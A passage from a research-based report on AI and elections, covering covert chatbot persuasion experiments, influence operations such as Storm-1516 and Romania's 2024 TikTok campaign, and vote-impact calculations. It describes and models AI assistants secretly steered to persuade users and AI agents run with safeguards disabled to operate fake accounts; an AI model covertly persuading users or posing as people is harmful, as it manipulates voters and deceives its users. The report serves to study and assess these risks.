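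That question doesn't record which way the opinion changed, so two people who both answer 50 may have moved in opposite directions. The study also had no control group that discussed something else, and people are often poor judges of what has influenced them. It therefore provides no effect size that can be compared with 0.034 or 0.36 SD. The dropout figures are more informative. Of 2,644 people who registered, 814 completed all four sessions, and the rest averaged about one. Those who stayed were presumably the people most willing to argue with a chatbot every week.

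### What users notice

Some participants in the basic income experiment sensed that the assistant had an agenda. The covert group rated it 0.13 SD higher on "trying to persuade" and 0.12 SD higher on feeling biased than did people who had the unmodified version throughout. The overt chatbot raised the same ratings by 1.55 and 1.28 SD. Covert persuasion was therefore much harder to notice, but it also changed opinions much less. The amount of suspicion relative to opinion change was about the same for both, although the covert effect is too imprecise for an exact comparison.

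People in the covert group were also less willing to recommend the assistant to a friend or to keep using it, each by 0.11 SD, or about 0.14 points on a five-point scale. Their trust in the assistant did not fall, and they sent about as many messages as everyone else. The researchers were paying them to hold ten conversations a week, so few had a reason to leave during the experiment. These results are evidence that covert persuasion irritates some users, but not that they would switch to a competitor.

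A chatbot would probably become less persuasive if users learned that a company was steering it. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, warned some participants that people can instruct chatbots to persuade and that chatbots may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning cut the change in political beliefs by 48%. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, found that short messages suggesting ChatGPT was biased against the participant's party reduced persuasion by 28%.

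Warnings worked less well in the bookshop. Telling people that the chatbot would promote some titles, and labelling those titles as sponsored, only reduced the share who chose a promoted title from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. People may be less defensive about a sales pitch for a book than about their politics.

Campaigns that openly use chatbots face a different problem, because people dislike the idea before they have seen a message. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in each of the US and the UK to name an issue they cared about. Participants then read that a campaign on the opposing side wanted to inform or persuade them, through either a person or an AI chatbot. On seven-point scales, using a chatbot instead of a person made the contact 0.58 points less acceptable in the US and 0.55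 points less acceptable in the UK. It also made people think worse of the organisation behind it and say they would be more likely to avoid campaigns in future.

Participants were as willing to talk with a chatbot as with a person. In the UK, people who usually avoid talking about politics were relatively more open to the chatbot, perhaps because disagreeing with software is less awkward. Participants were reacting to a description, so the results can't establish how many people would reply to a real message. But they suggest that using a chatbot could damage a campaign's reputation even among people who never talk to the chatbot.

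### How far the result extends

Before the basic income results appeared, Simon (2026) suggested in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that AI's success in studies might be hard to turn into influence outside them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, went further and argued that it does not carry over. The experiment supports Simon's more cautious claim, because it found a small effect and tested only one way of using a chatbot to persuade.

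Velez and colleagues gave covert persuasion favourable conditions in several respects. People have had little reason to take sides on basic income, and politicians from Donald Trump to Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas. Views on presidential candidates should be much harder to change. The payments and suggested topics also created more opportunities for persuasion than ordinary use would.

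A determined company could still do more than the researchers did. It could train the model to be persuasive, which the researchers did not attempt, and let it argue at greater length. It could also change the sources the assistant finds and cites. Its users might have relied on the assistant for years instead of weeks, and they would not have been told in a consent form that they might encounter persuasive information.

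The company could also promote one party across many subjects instead of one policy. That would solve much of the problem of rare openings, because taxes, schools, crime and petrol prices would all provide them. The experiment's results cannot be used to predict the effect of such a campaign, and nobody has measured one in the same way. Velez and colleagues expect it would be easier to catch, since outside auditors could ask the same questions repeatedly and notice when the answers became more political.

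How long the covert effect lasted is also unknown. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks after the first but cancelled it because the effect was so small.

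## How influence operations obtain repeated exposure

An outside operator has to reach voters through platforms it doesn't own, and keep reaching them while those platforms delete its accounts and news coverage shifts to other topics.

### From an invented story to a chatbot's answer

Researchers call one common method narrative laundering, by analogy with money laundering. *State-sponsored agenda setting* (Warren, Linvill and Saucier, 2026) divides it into placement, layering and integration. Suppose an operator wants to stop Daniel's rail line and invents a story that the transport minister accepted a villa from the builder. Placement puts the story online, perhaps as a video of a supposed whistleblower or an article on a site that imitates a newspaper. During layering, increasingly respectable-looking sources repeat it. Integration begins when real people who believe the story share it.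 Daniel may then hear about the villa from a friend who has never seen the original video.

An operator can spread a story through fake accounts or pay people who already have an audience. The Russian-aligned campaign Storm-1516 mostly pays people with an audience. Viginum, a French government unit, examined 77 of the campaign's stories and found that influencers did most of the spreading, with no sign of large bot networks. Warren and colleagues cite a CNN report in which a pro-Trump influencer said a Russian agent had paid him $100 to post a fake video about voter fraud. Stories can also travel quickly between countries. DFRLab's *Russia banned Armenian tomatoes. A fake Politico story blamed Europe* (2026) describes a fabricated claim that coordinated actors spread in eighteen languages in 29 hours.

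Likes and comments, whether real or fake, can then lift the story in a ranked feed. Some people who see it will look it up and may encounter it again in search results or chatbot answers. If no reliable outlet has written about the minister's villa yet, those results and answers may contain only the operator's version. Researchers call this lack of reliable coverage a data void.

A story can fail at any of these steps, and one that passes them all can still reach mainly people who already disliked the minister.

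### Who received Russia's posts in 2016

Some of the most detailed evidence on who receives such material comes from the 2016 US election, when Russia's Internet Research Agency ran Twitter accounts that impersonated Americans. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues surveyed 1,496 American users several times during the campaign and collected the posts that appeared in their timelines (*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, 2023).

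An estimated 32 million Americans had at least one post from Russia's Internet Research Agency in their Twitter timelines in the eight months before the 2016 election. But 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. In the last month of the campaign, the average timeline contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. If exposure was as concentrated in that month as in the whole period, the top 1% of users would have had about 280 Russian posts a day, the next 9% about 12, and everyone else about one every eleven days. Only the top 10%, about 150 people in the sample, would then have had sustained exposure.

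Those people were mostly poor targets for persuasion. Users who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their timelines as Democrats or Independents did, and most of them presumably favoured Trump anyway. Few users followed the fake accounts directly. By election day, 75% to 80% of exposures came through retweets, usually by ordinary people the user followed.

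Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's positions on issues, their perception of polarisation or their vote. For all but one of 18 outcomes on issues and polarisation, they could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 SD. This limit is fairly loose, since switching on X's algorithm in 2023 moved political views by only 0.12 SD. For votes, their model predicts that exposure lowered Trump's support in the sample by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points lower to 0.78 points higher. The study was also observational, so people with many Russian posts in their timelines may have differed from others in ways that hid an effect. It covered only Twitter and did not examine the hacking that accompanied the campaign.

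### Romania's 2024 presidential election

The Romanian operation appears to have reached a much larger share of the electorate. *Undermining democracy*, a report by EDMO, a European network of fact-checkers and researchers, says that polls published days before the first round on 24 November 2024 put the prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu, first, with George Simion and Elena Lasconi competing for second place. Instead Călin Georgescu, a little-known independent with nationalist and pro-Russian views, came first with 22.94% of the vote, followed by Lasconi with 19.18% and Ciolacu with 19.15%.

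The gap between Georgescu's polling and his result is a poor guide to the operation's effect. An exit poll on election day gave him only 16%, seven points below his result. Late persuasion cannot explain that difference, because exit polls question people who have just voted. The pollsters may have missed many of his supporters, or his supporters may have preferred not to name him. Earlier polls could have underestimated him for the same reasons.

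On 4 December President Klaus Iohannis declassified documents from the intelligence services and the interior ministry. According to SiliconANGLE's *EU opens probe into TikTok over possible Russian interference in Romanian election* (2024), they described a network of about 25,000 TikTok accounts that promoted Georgescu and became active only weeks before the vote. The documents also alleged about €1 million in undeclared promotion, though Georgescu had reported spending nothing.

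*The Great Data Standoff* (Goanta, Zannettou and colleagues, 2025) groups the preliminary evidence into three methods. A network of accounts posted positive comments on videos about Georgescu, which raised engagement and led TikTok to suggest searches about him. In at least one campaign, influencers described an ideal candidate without naming one or disclosing that their posts were advertising. Supporters also used TikTok's livestream gifts, which viewers buy with virtual coins, to amplify political content. EDMO reports that the main campaign hashtag reached 100 million views. That is about 11 views for every vote cast in the first round, although the total includes repeat views and may include views from abroad or from fake accounts.

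TikTok reported finding 27,217 fake accounts, run through a seller of fake engagement, that posted comments supporting Georgescu and Simion's party, AUR. However, Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok's interference in Romania's cancelled 2024 elections* (2026) dates this activity to December 2024, after the first round. The total is close to the 25,000 in the declassified documents, but these may not be the same accounts. TikTok also removed six covert networks aimed at Romanians during 2024, according to Hodea's *TikTok riscă o amendă de până la 6% din cifra de afaceri* (2026).

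It is less clear how much the fake activity changed what real users saw. In a test by the campaign group Global Witness, TikTok's main feed strongly favoured Georgescu over Lasconi. DSA Observatory's *TikTok and the Romanian elections* points out that this could have resulted from manipulation or from the behaviour of ordinary users who liked his videos. Outside evidence is also limited. Goanta and colleagues note that journalists had to collect TikTok data themselves or rely on third-party tools, and that the intelligence agencies did not explain clearly how they investigated the platform.

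Responsibility is disputed. According to EDMO, the declassified documents described signs of a state actor and technical infrastructure with links to Russia. OCCRP's *EU to Investigate TikTok Over Romania's Cancelled Presidential Elections* reports that European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen cited "serious indications" of foreign interference. Russia denied interfering, according to Fortune (2024). The methods alone are not enough to identify the culprit, because anyone can buy fake engagement, and payments for videos about an unnamed ideal candidate don't reveal whom the buyer wanted to help.

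Romania's Constitutional Court ordered a recount on 28 November and validated the first round on 2 December. Four days later, after Romanians abroad had begun voting in the runoff, it annulled the result. The European Court of Human Rights refused Georgescu's request to suspend the annulment.

The European Commission opened a formal case against TikTok on 17 December 2024 under the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections. The law sets no deadline for such cases (AFP in Fortune, 2024), and almost two years later the Commission has not announced a finding. In October 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that TikTok could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover and that the Commission was also drawing evidence from other elections (Hodea). In November, the Commission announced a provisional finding that concerned repeated exposure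 to videos on subjects such as sadness and body image, rather than elections (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*).

A decision against TikTok in the election case would establish that the company had managed the risks badly, but it wouldn't establish that the operation had changed the result. The number of votes the operation moved is unknown, and EDMO describes its effect on voters as hard to quantify. Georgescu finished 350,641 votes ahead of Ciolacu, who came third. If everyone the operation won over would otherwise have stayed at home, it would have needed to supply about one in six of Georgescu's votes to put him in the runoff. If they would otherwise have voted for Ciolacu or Lasconi, fewer would have been enough. EDMO also points to voters' frustration with the established parties and notes that most of the campaign's themes had circulated online long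 before the campaign began.

### Changing the conversation

Warren and colleagues tried to measure what people discuss and search for, which is easier to observe than votes. They studied Storm-1516, a network with reported links to Russian military intelligence, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026). Its members are thought to include former staff of the "troll factory" founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, which was behind the 2016 posts.

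Between July 2023 and December 2024, the network released 11 false stories about luxuries that Volodymyr Zelensky or his wife had supposedly bought, including yachts, a Bugatti and Cartier jewellery. Almost nobody had mentioned Zelensky and Cartier together before, so the researchers could follow each story by counting posts on X that contained both words. They also had a language model judge whether each of 40,000 sampled posts accused him of corruption, and used Google's data on search interest. The table shows the change in each share, in percentage points, from the four weeks before a story's release. An asterisk marks changes that could be due to chance.

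| Share of posts or searches about Zelensky | Week of release | 1 week later | 2 weeks later | 3 weeks later | 4 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts containing the story's keywords | +7.6 | +0.9 | +1.6* | +0.3* | +0.3* |
| Posts implying that he is corrupt | +6.8 | −0.6* | −0.6* | +2.0* | +0.7* |
| Google searches containing the keywords | +5.3 | +2.5 | +0.8 | +0.4* | +0.3* |

About 10% of posts about Zelensky implied corruption before a story came out, and the share rose to 17% in the week of its release. The stories therefore added to the existing accusations rather than replacing them. Fact-checkers examined almost all the stories, often quickly, but posts debunking claims of corruption made up less than 0.4% of the discussion.

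The effect on the conversation was large but brief. Only about an eighth of the increase in posts about a story remained the following week. At that rate, releasing a similar story every week would keep people discussing the subject but would raise its share of the conversation only about 13% higher than a single story does. Over the whole 18 months, the 11 stories raised the share of posts implying corruption by about a tenth, from roughly 10 posts in 100 to 11. Warren and colleagues calculate that if the network's other stories had the same effect, the network may have influenced 7% to 10% of the discussion of its chosen subjects throughout the period. They did not measure those other stories, which appeared about once a week.

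The estimates are valid only if nothing else made people talk about Zelensky's finances in the same weeks. With only 11 stories, one such news event could distort the average, although the first-week increases held up under a test designed for small samples. The keyword counts include posts that mocked or questioned a story, and the language model missed about four in ten of the posts that human coders classed as accusations. Fake accounts might have written some of the posts, but removing the accounts with the fewest followers did not shrink the effect, and the rise in Google searches also suggests that real people were paying attention. The sample of stories may also be biased, because researchers can study only the stories they have traced to the network and may have missed those that nobody shared.

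None of this shows that anyone thought worse of Zelensky. A person who searches for his yacht may be checking the story because it sounds false. Linvill argues in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, an interview with Jackson and Hendrix (2026), that the network's main aim is to change what people talk about, because politicians may mistake the conversation for public opinion. Congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene linked to the yacht story while arguing against aid to Ukraine, and Meduza reports that JD Vance repeated another story. But politicians may repeat a story because it supports a position they already hold, so these cases do not establish that the network changed policy.

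Warren and colleagues also argue that studies like Eady and colleagues' can underestimate an operation's influence. If a voter hears about the yacht from a friend, a study that counts only posts from Russian accounts will treat that voter as unexposed, so comparing exposed with unexposed people will miss part of the effect. Similarly, experiments on individual users can miss a feed algorithm's effect on a whole country. The objection is sound, but it doesn't establish that there was an indirect effect for Eady and colleagues to miss.

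### When chatbots repeat the story

Storm-1516 also appears to have targeted the 2026 US midterms. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, an account on X posted a video that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of sexual abuse. The video was probably AI-generated. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, more than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account. The analysis company Graphika and other researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, which had spread a similar falsehood about Tim Walz during the 2024 campaign.

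The next morning NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, found that Google's Gemini, Google's AI summaries and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the accusation. The Google summary cited pages that did not mention the accusation. Both companies had announced safeguards for the midterms a month earlier. It is unclear whether Storm-1516 had set out to influence chatbots or had benefited from a data void.

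Jessica Brandt, who wrote the Council's article, argues that chatbots helped the falsehood reach a far broader audience than a social media post could. The available figures do not support that claim, because they include the video's views but not the number of people who asked a chatbot about Talarico. A chatbot seldom brings up a scandal unprompted, so many of those who asked had probably heard the rumour already. Its answer could still do damage by confirming the rumour to someone trying to check it. A provider can correct such an answer for all its users at once, without having to find every copy as a platform must with a video.

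The Global Disinformation Index tested two models more systematically in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). It reports that Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71% of 128. The researchers chose contested topics with little or no mainstream coverage, known as data voids, so the figures do not describe how chatbots handle ordinary political questions. A local referendum on a rail line might remain a data void, whereas a presidential race attracts too much reporting to stay one for long.

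### Campaigns run by AI agents

Storm-1516 still relies heavily on people to spread its stories. In September 2026 *The New York Times* reported on other operations that had handed most of this work to AI agents, which can operate software and complete tasks on their own. The operators used Chinese models that anyone can download, usually with the safeguards switched off. According to the version of the story on ChinaTechNews, *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), hundreds of agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, wrote the posts and coordinated their messages. Investigators traced some of the campaigns to the Chinese and Iranian governments and two others to private companies in Israel.

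The Iranian agents posed as ordinary Americans in large cities, shared memes critical of the Republican Party and tagged journalists and politicians. Their accounts had almost 80,000 followers in the first half of 2026. This figure is only a rough measure of exposure, because followers can be fake and real ones may not see a given post.

One of the Israeli companies, IntelEye, used agents to comment on posts about the country's approaching election, both for and against Benjamin Netanyahu. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026) reports that IntelEye bought 10,000 accounts, of which only about 1,000 worked. Its co-founder Maor Sellek denies running an influence campaign and describes the project as defensive research. He says the agents' comments did little to increase engagement, though he has a reason to play down their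 impact.

People familiar with the campaigns called them crude. The agents had much of the independence that researchers expect of AI swarms, but the published accounts contain no evidence that the agents learned from voters' reactions. Meta said in August 2026 that AI is now part of systems that can produce, adapt and distribute content with little human help, but it gave no details of the campaigns it had found.

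### What AI changes for an operator

AI agents most clearly reduce the cost of labour. They can open accounts and write posts around the clock, and when they run on the operator's own computers, no AI company can shut them down. A small organisation can therefore produce as much content as once required a large staff.

Producing more content does not guarantee a larger audience. In 2016, 1% of the Russian accounts supplied 89% of the Russian posts in people's timelines. Paying an influencer $100 may achieve more than running another thousand accounts that nobody follows. Sellers of fake engagement in Romania could also supply tens of thousands of accounts, and nobody has reported that they needed AI agents to do so.

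AI could make a greater difference by testing messages rapidly, as Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to do, but this is still mostly a forecast.

It is harder to judge how persuasive these agents are. The Iranian and Israeli agents mostly posted and commented, which gave them little chance to use the long, fact-filled arguments that AI used to outperform human experts in experiments. DiResta concludes that AI can improve both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that their effect on public opinion is still uncertain. An agent that drew voters into long private conversations would come closer to the experimental conditions, if voters kept replying to a stranger.

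## From changed attitudes to changed election results

Changing someone's opinion affects an election only if the person is still persuaded on polling day and then votes. The other side may also be winning people over. For each of these reasons, the effect on the election result can be smaller than the effect measured in a survey.

### How one point becomes 3,000 votes

Suppose one million people will vote in the referendum on the rail line, and an AI company secretly instructs its assistant to argue for the line. The table shows how the effect carries through to the vote count.

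| Step | Value | Basis | People left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the assistant | 30% | Assumption | 300,000 |
| Oppose the line at first | Half | Assumption | 150,000 |
| Change sides because of the assistant | 1 in 100 | Experimental estimate | 1,500 |
| Still persuaded on polling day | All | Assumption | 1,500 |
| Vote | All | Assumption | 1,500 |
| Offset by the No campaign | None | Assumption | 1,500 |

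Each of the 1,500 takes a vote away from No and gives one to Yes, so the margin changes by 3,000 votes, or 0.3 percentage points. If the line would otherwise have lost by 501,000 votes to 499,000, it now wins by 500,500 to 499,500.

The figure of 1 in 100 comes from the eight-week covert experiment by Velez and colleagues, and its interval includes zero. It is an intent-to-treat effect, so it already accounts for how rarely the subject came up. The researchers counted neutral answers as votes against the policy. In a real referendum, some neutral people would not vote, and persuading one of them to vote Yes would change the margin by one vote instead of two.

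The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Votes moved | Change in margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,500 | 0.3 |
| Only 10% of voters use the assistant | 500 | 0.1 |
| Only a fifth of its users oppose the line at first | 600 | 0.12 |
| Shift at the top of the interval (3.7 points) | 5,550 | 1.11 |
| Shift at the bottom of the interval (−1.6 points) | −2,400 | −0.48 |
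| Shift as large as after an overt conversation (21 points) | 31,500 | 6.3 |
| Half of the effect fades before polling day | 750 | 0.15 |
| Only half of the people persuaded vote | 750 | 0.15 |
| A rival assistant used by 20% of voters argues equally well for No | 500 net | 0.1 |

These reductions multiply, so if only 10% of voters use the assistant, half of the effect fades, and half of the people persuaded stay at home, the company moves 125 votes. The 6.3-point swing would require all 150,000 opponents to have a long conversation with the assistant about the rail line just before voting.

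The size of the shift is the most uncertain input, but timing could matter almost as much. If the effect faded as fast as it did in the smaller experiment on the same platform, which was about social media, a remark made four weeks before the vote would keep about half its effect, and one made on the morning of the vote would keep nearly all of it.

### What happens in real campaigns

A field experiment on a real campaign can measure several of these steps together. If researchers randomly choose which voters a campaign contacts and compare the two groups near election day, the result reflects how much the effect has faded and how the other side has responded.

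*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 such experiments and found an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate. Nine new experiments, which increased the evidence on personal contact tenfold, also averaged zero. By contrast, in the June 2026 study comparing AI with human persuaders, the humans moved people's views on UK policy by 7.3 points in a single text conversation. Choosing a president differs from rating a policy, but the gap is a reason to expect that AI's larger effects would also shrink in a general election.

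Persuasion can work in some cases even though its average effect is zero. PoliSciData, a teaching site that summarises the paper, lists two. A campaign can persuade voters when the opposing candidate has unusually unpopular positions and the campaign invests heavily in finding persuadable voters. Contact long before election day can also have an immediate effect, which later fades.

Finding those voters can gain a campaign votes. *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) describes how the canvassing organisation Working America ran early experiments to learn who responded to its visits. In one state, targeting based on these experiments gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting based on polls, experience and intuition.

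Political advertising also seems to have small effects. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck reported in 2020 on 59 randomised experiments with political advertisements, and the effects were small regardless of the message, sender, audience or stage of the campaign. Velez and colleagues found that an assistant that secretly argued with its users for eight weeks shifted their opinions of a policy by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, which they describe as comparable to the effect of such advertisements on how favourably people see a candidate. The comparison is only approximate because opinions of a policy differ from opinions of politicians.

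Two much larger trials tested digital advertising during elections, and *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a 2025 review of AI's influence on elections, summarises both. Aggarwal and colleagues showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, or about three a day. The campaign had a small effect on which side's supporters turned out. This is the heaviest sustained exposure tested in a field experiment on voters, and its small effect is hard to reconcile with the idea that the effects of repeated doses simply add up. If each ad had moved support by only a hundredth of a percentage point and nothing had faded, 754 ads would have moved it by 7.5 points. However, the reported effect is on turnout rather than support, and an ad is a much weaker dose than a conversation.

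In the other trial, Allcott and colleagues removed political ads from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election. They found no effect on turnout, participation, polarisation, political knowledge, opinions of the candidates or belief in the election's legitimacy. It is easier to read too much into this result, because the trial removed both sides' ads, whose effects may have been cancelling each other out. It did not test what would happen if a platform hid only one party's ads.

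### The cost of a persuaded voter

A campaign with a fixed budget needs to know whether chatbots win more votes per dollar than its usual methods. Chen and colleagues built their framework around this comparison, multiplying the cost of getting a voter's attention by the number of voters the campaign must reach to persuade one.

The first experiment compared a chatbot with a three-minute video of a teacher, both arguing that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. Support rose by about 13 percentage points in both groups, and about 5 points of this remained five weeks later. In a second experiment, 30- to 60-second campaign ads on three issues were about as persuasive as the chatbot.

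To estimate the cost of persuading people with ads, Chen and colleagues had to guess how much of the survey effect would survive in a real campaign, where viewers can look away. The 12 experts who replied gave a median of 14%, with answers from 1% to 60%. The researchers used the lowest answer, which reduces the survey effect from 5 percentage points to 0.05, or one persuaded voter for every 2,000 views. Campaign professionals said YouTube ads that viewers cannot skip cost $50 per 1,000 views, so one persuaded voter costs $100.

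For chatbots, the researchers tried recruiting people themselves, spending about $200 on Meta ads that invited people to talk to a chatbot. The ads produced 55 conversations, which cost $3.68 each, including the cost of running the model. At 5 percentage points per conversation, persuading one person takes 20 conversations and costs $74. Offering $1 for taking part reduced the cost per person persuaded to $53, although that figure includes people who typed only one message. Recruiting through Prolific, a website where people take paid surveys, reduced it to $48.

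Chatbots look cheaper in these figures only because the researchers reduced the ads' effect by 99% and left the chatbots' effect unchanged. They acknowledge this, and add that people recruited through Prolific seemed more willing to engage than those from Meta. The table shows what the same costs imply under other assumptions.

| Share of the survey effect that survives | Cost per voter persuaded by ads | Cost per voter persuaded by chatbots |
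|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | $4,800–7,400 |
| 14% | $7 | $340–530 |
| 50% | $2 | $96–148 |
| 100% | $1 | $48–74 |

The published comparison uses the top row for ads and the bottom row for chatbots. Within any row, ads are about 50 to 75 times cheaper, because showing someone an ad costs five cents and starting a conversation costs dollars. The right comparison is probably somewhere in between, because people who answer a chatbot are at least paying attention, so chatbots should lose less of their effect outside a survey than ads do. Velez and colleagues' overt conversation was roughly half as persuasive among ordinary registered voters as among a survey panel, which would put chatbots in the third row. They would then cost about the same as ads that keep 1% of their effect and far more than ads that keep 14%.

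Newer models have made chatbots somewhat more competitive with ads. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, four models available in August 2025 raised support for the same immigration policy by an average of 20.3 points, against 13.5 for an advocate's video. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 and 5.9, though the 5.9 is an estimate carried over from the earlier study. Chatbots that are one and a half to two times as persuasive per contact are still less cost-effective if each contact costs 50 times as much, unless ads lose far more of their effect in practice than chatbots do.

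Reaching enough people is also a problem. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the US, so talking to all of them would gain about 5,500 votes. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta ad offering $1, only 73 wrote at least two messages. At that rate, showing the ad to 130 million Americans would produce 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. Chen and colleagues calculate that a month of YouTube ads could reach 42 million people and gain 21,000 votes, again using the 1% assumption. All these vote estimates are based on changes in support for a policy, so a campaign for a well-known candidate should expect fewer.

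Under this framework, a campaign would win 50% more votes with a model that was 50% more persuasive, but it would gain about as much if 1.3% of people accepted its invitation instead of 0.9%. A company whose assistant people already use does not have to recruit them or pay for the conversations.

### How often voters bring up politics

For that company, the limit is how often its users discuss politics. The September figures for Claude come from a sample of 250,000 conversations reported in Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). In the US, 0.51% of conversations were about elections or voting, and users asked for a voting recommendation in 0.01%, or only about 25 conversations in the sample. About 5.75% of conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues.

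Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* analysed Anthropic's data from April and May 2026 using a narrower definition of politics. Political conversations made up about 0.5% of US conversations, about the same share as home furnishing. Nearly half of them ended in an explanation, and only 3% ended in advice or a recommendation. In eight states that held primaries in May, the share of political conversations rose by about 20% compared with 22 states that voted later.

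The rise before the general election was far larger. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), about 10% of US conversations on Election Day touched on politics, and more than 5% were about elections or voting, about ten times the September share. Most people still wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. But they were much more likely to ask for help deciding in judicial races and on ballot measures.

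A September figure therefore understates how many chances an assistant has to influence voters. Many of the additional chances come when an effect has hardly any time to fade, but also when many people have already voted or made up their minds. Requests for information carry some risk too, since an assistant could favour a candidate through its choice of facts.

These are shares of conversations on one company's consumer service. Many people use Claude for work, and users of other chatbots may talk about politics more or less often.

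### Are the fears exaggerated?

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argue that AI-generated misinformation is unlikely to change election results much. A message seldom overrides voters' interests, experiences and party loyalties, which often form early in life. A false or slanted message also has to get people's attention before it can influence them, and the internet already contains far more misinformation than anyone reads. Simon and Altay think a larger supply would change little, because people who consume misinformation mostly look for claims that fit what they already believe. More realistic fakes wouldn't change much either, because a real photograph with a false caption works well enough. Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* adds that AI makes misinformation cheaper for influence operations to produce but no cheaper to distribute.

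Simon and Altay also doubt that repetition makes much difference outside the laboratory. They cite research in which repeating Donald Trump's false statements made Republicans believe them more and Democrats believe them less. They worry that focusing on AI distracts from older threats, such as laws that stop people from voting and the intimidation of election officials.

Some of their evidence is out of date. They wrote that language models were not necessarily more persuasive than the best existing messages, but models have since been more persuasive than both campaign ads and champion debaters. They also cited a survey in which only 7% of people used generative AI for political news and information, a figure unlikely to hold for voters in November 2026. Their argument about attention has held up better. Velez and colleagues worked hard to create openings for their assistant, yet 40% of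 its users never encountered the subject.

The argument applies less to a company whose feed or assistant people already use. Simon and Altay themselves say that persuasion succeeds through trusted sources and strong arguments, and a good assistant fits that description quite well.

They also point out that the AI disasters many people predicted for the 2024 elections did not happen. This is good evidence against very large effects, but little evidence for or against an effect of 0.3 points, which nobody could detect in an election result, given how far polls can miss.

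#### Close races

Velez and colleagues write that effects as small as theirs could matter in a close election. In the first round of Romania's 2024 presidential election, 0.03 percentage points separated second place, which earned a spot in the runoff, from third. But a rainy afternoon or a candidate's bad interview could also decide a race that close, so a company trying to swing one particular election with a 0.3-point effect would usually fail.

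Algorithmic influence is more likely to change an election result if it favours the same party everywhere. Suppose 20 of a parliament's 400 seats are decided by less than 2 percentage points, with margins spread evenly across that range, and the favoured party is losing ten of them. A 0.3-point shift in every margin towards that party would win it one or two extra seats, which could change who governs if the parliament is closely divided.

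#### Primaries and little-known candidates

The evidence of zero average effects comes from general elections, where most voters can rely on party labels. Candidates in a primary share a party, and in many local races most voters don't know the candidates. Simon and Altay accept that AI-generated content could have a stronger effect where voters have little other information.

Before a local school board election, the persuasion researcher David Rand uploaded an hour-long video of a campaign forum to an AI assistant, asked which candidates best matched his values and used the research to choose (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Friends who followed local politics more closely than he did agreed with his reasoning. This is a sensible use of the technology, but it gives the assistant far more influence than a passing remark about petrol costs would.

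Suppose 20,000 people vote for a local judge and 5% of them ask the same assistant whom to choose. If the assistant's hidden preference for one candidate changes the choice of 20% of them, 200 votes switch to that candidate and the margin shifts by 2 points. The 20% is a guess, but it is close to the gain from concealed promotion in the experiment where a chatbot recommended e-books. Researchers have not yet run a comparable experiment with candidates. The calculation also assumes that voters follow the advice without checking it.

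#### Harm without persuasion

An assistant could also affect a result without changing anyone's opinion, by encouraging one side's supporters to vote. In the rail referendum, raising turnout by one percentage point among the 150,000 users who already support the line would add 1,500 votes. The margin would change by 1,500 instead of 3,000, because the other side loses no votes. Judging by the petition experiments, supporters are also easier to move to action. Discouraging opponents from voting has the same effect on the margin, and Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year* warns of generated content that appears at the last minute, when there is little time to correct it, and tries to deter people from voting.

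A campaign can influence what people talk about without persuading them. Storm-1516's stories briefly changed the conversation about Zelensky, whether or not anyone believed them. This kind of effect could change which issues politicians address, but a calculation that starts with changed votes doesn't include it.

Fakes can also make people doubt what is real. In 2024, a claim that photographs of a crowd greeting Kamala Harris were fake went viral, although thousands of people had been there. Atlantic Council (2024) discusses this case alongside the "liar's dividend", the advantage a politician gains by dismissing genuine evidence of wrongdoing as AI-generated. Warnings about AI may make this worse if they teach people to distrust everything.

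The annulment in Romania shows how much disruption a loss of confidence can cause. Nobody has established how many votes the TikTok operation moved, yet more than nine million people had to vote again. An assistant found to have secretly favoured one side could cause a similar crisis even if it had moved only 1,500 votes, because the losing side could not know the number was so small.

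## How developers and regulators test for persuasion now

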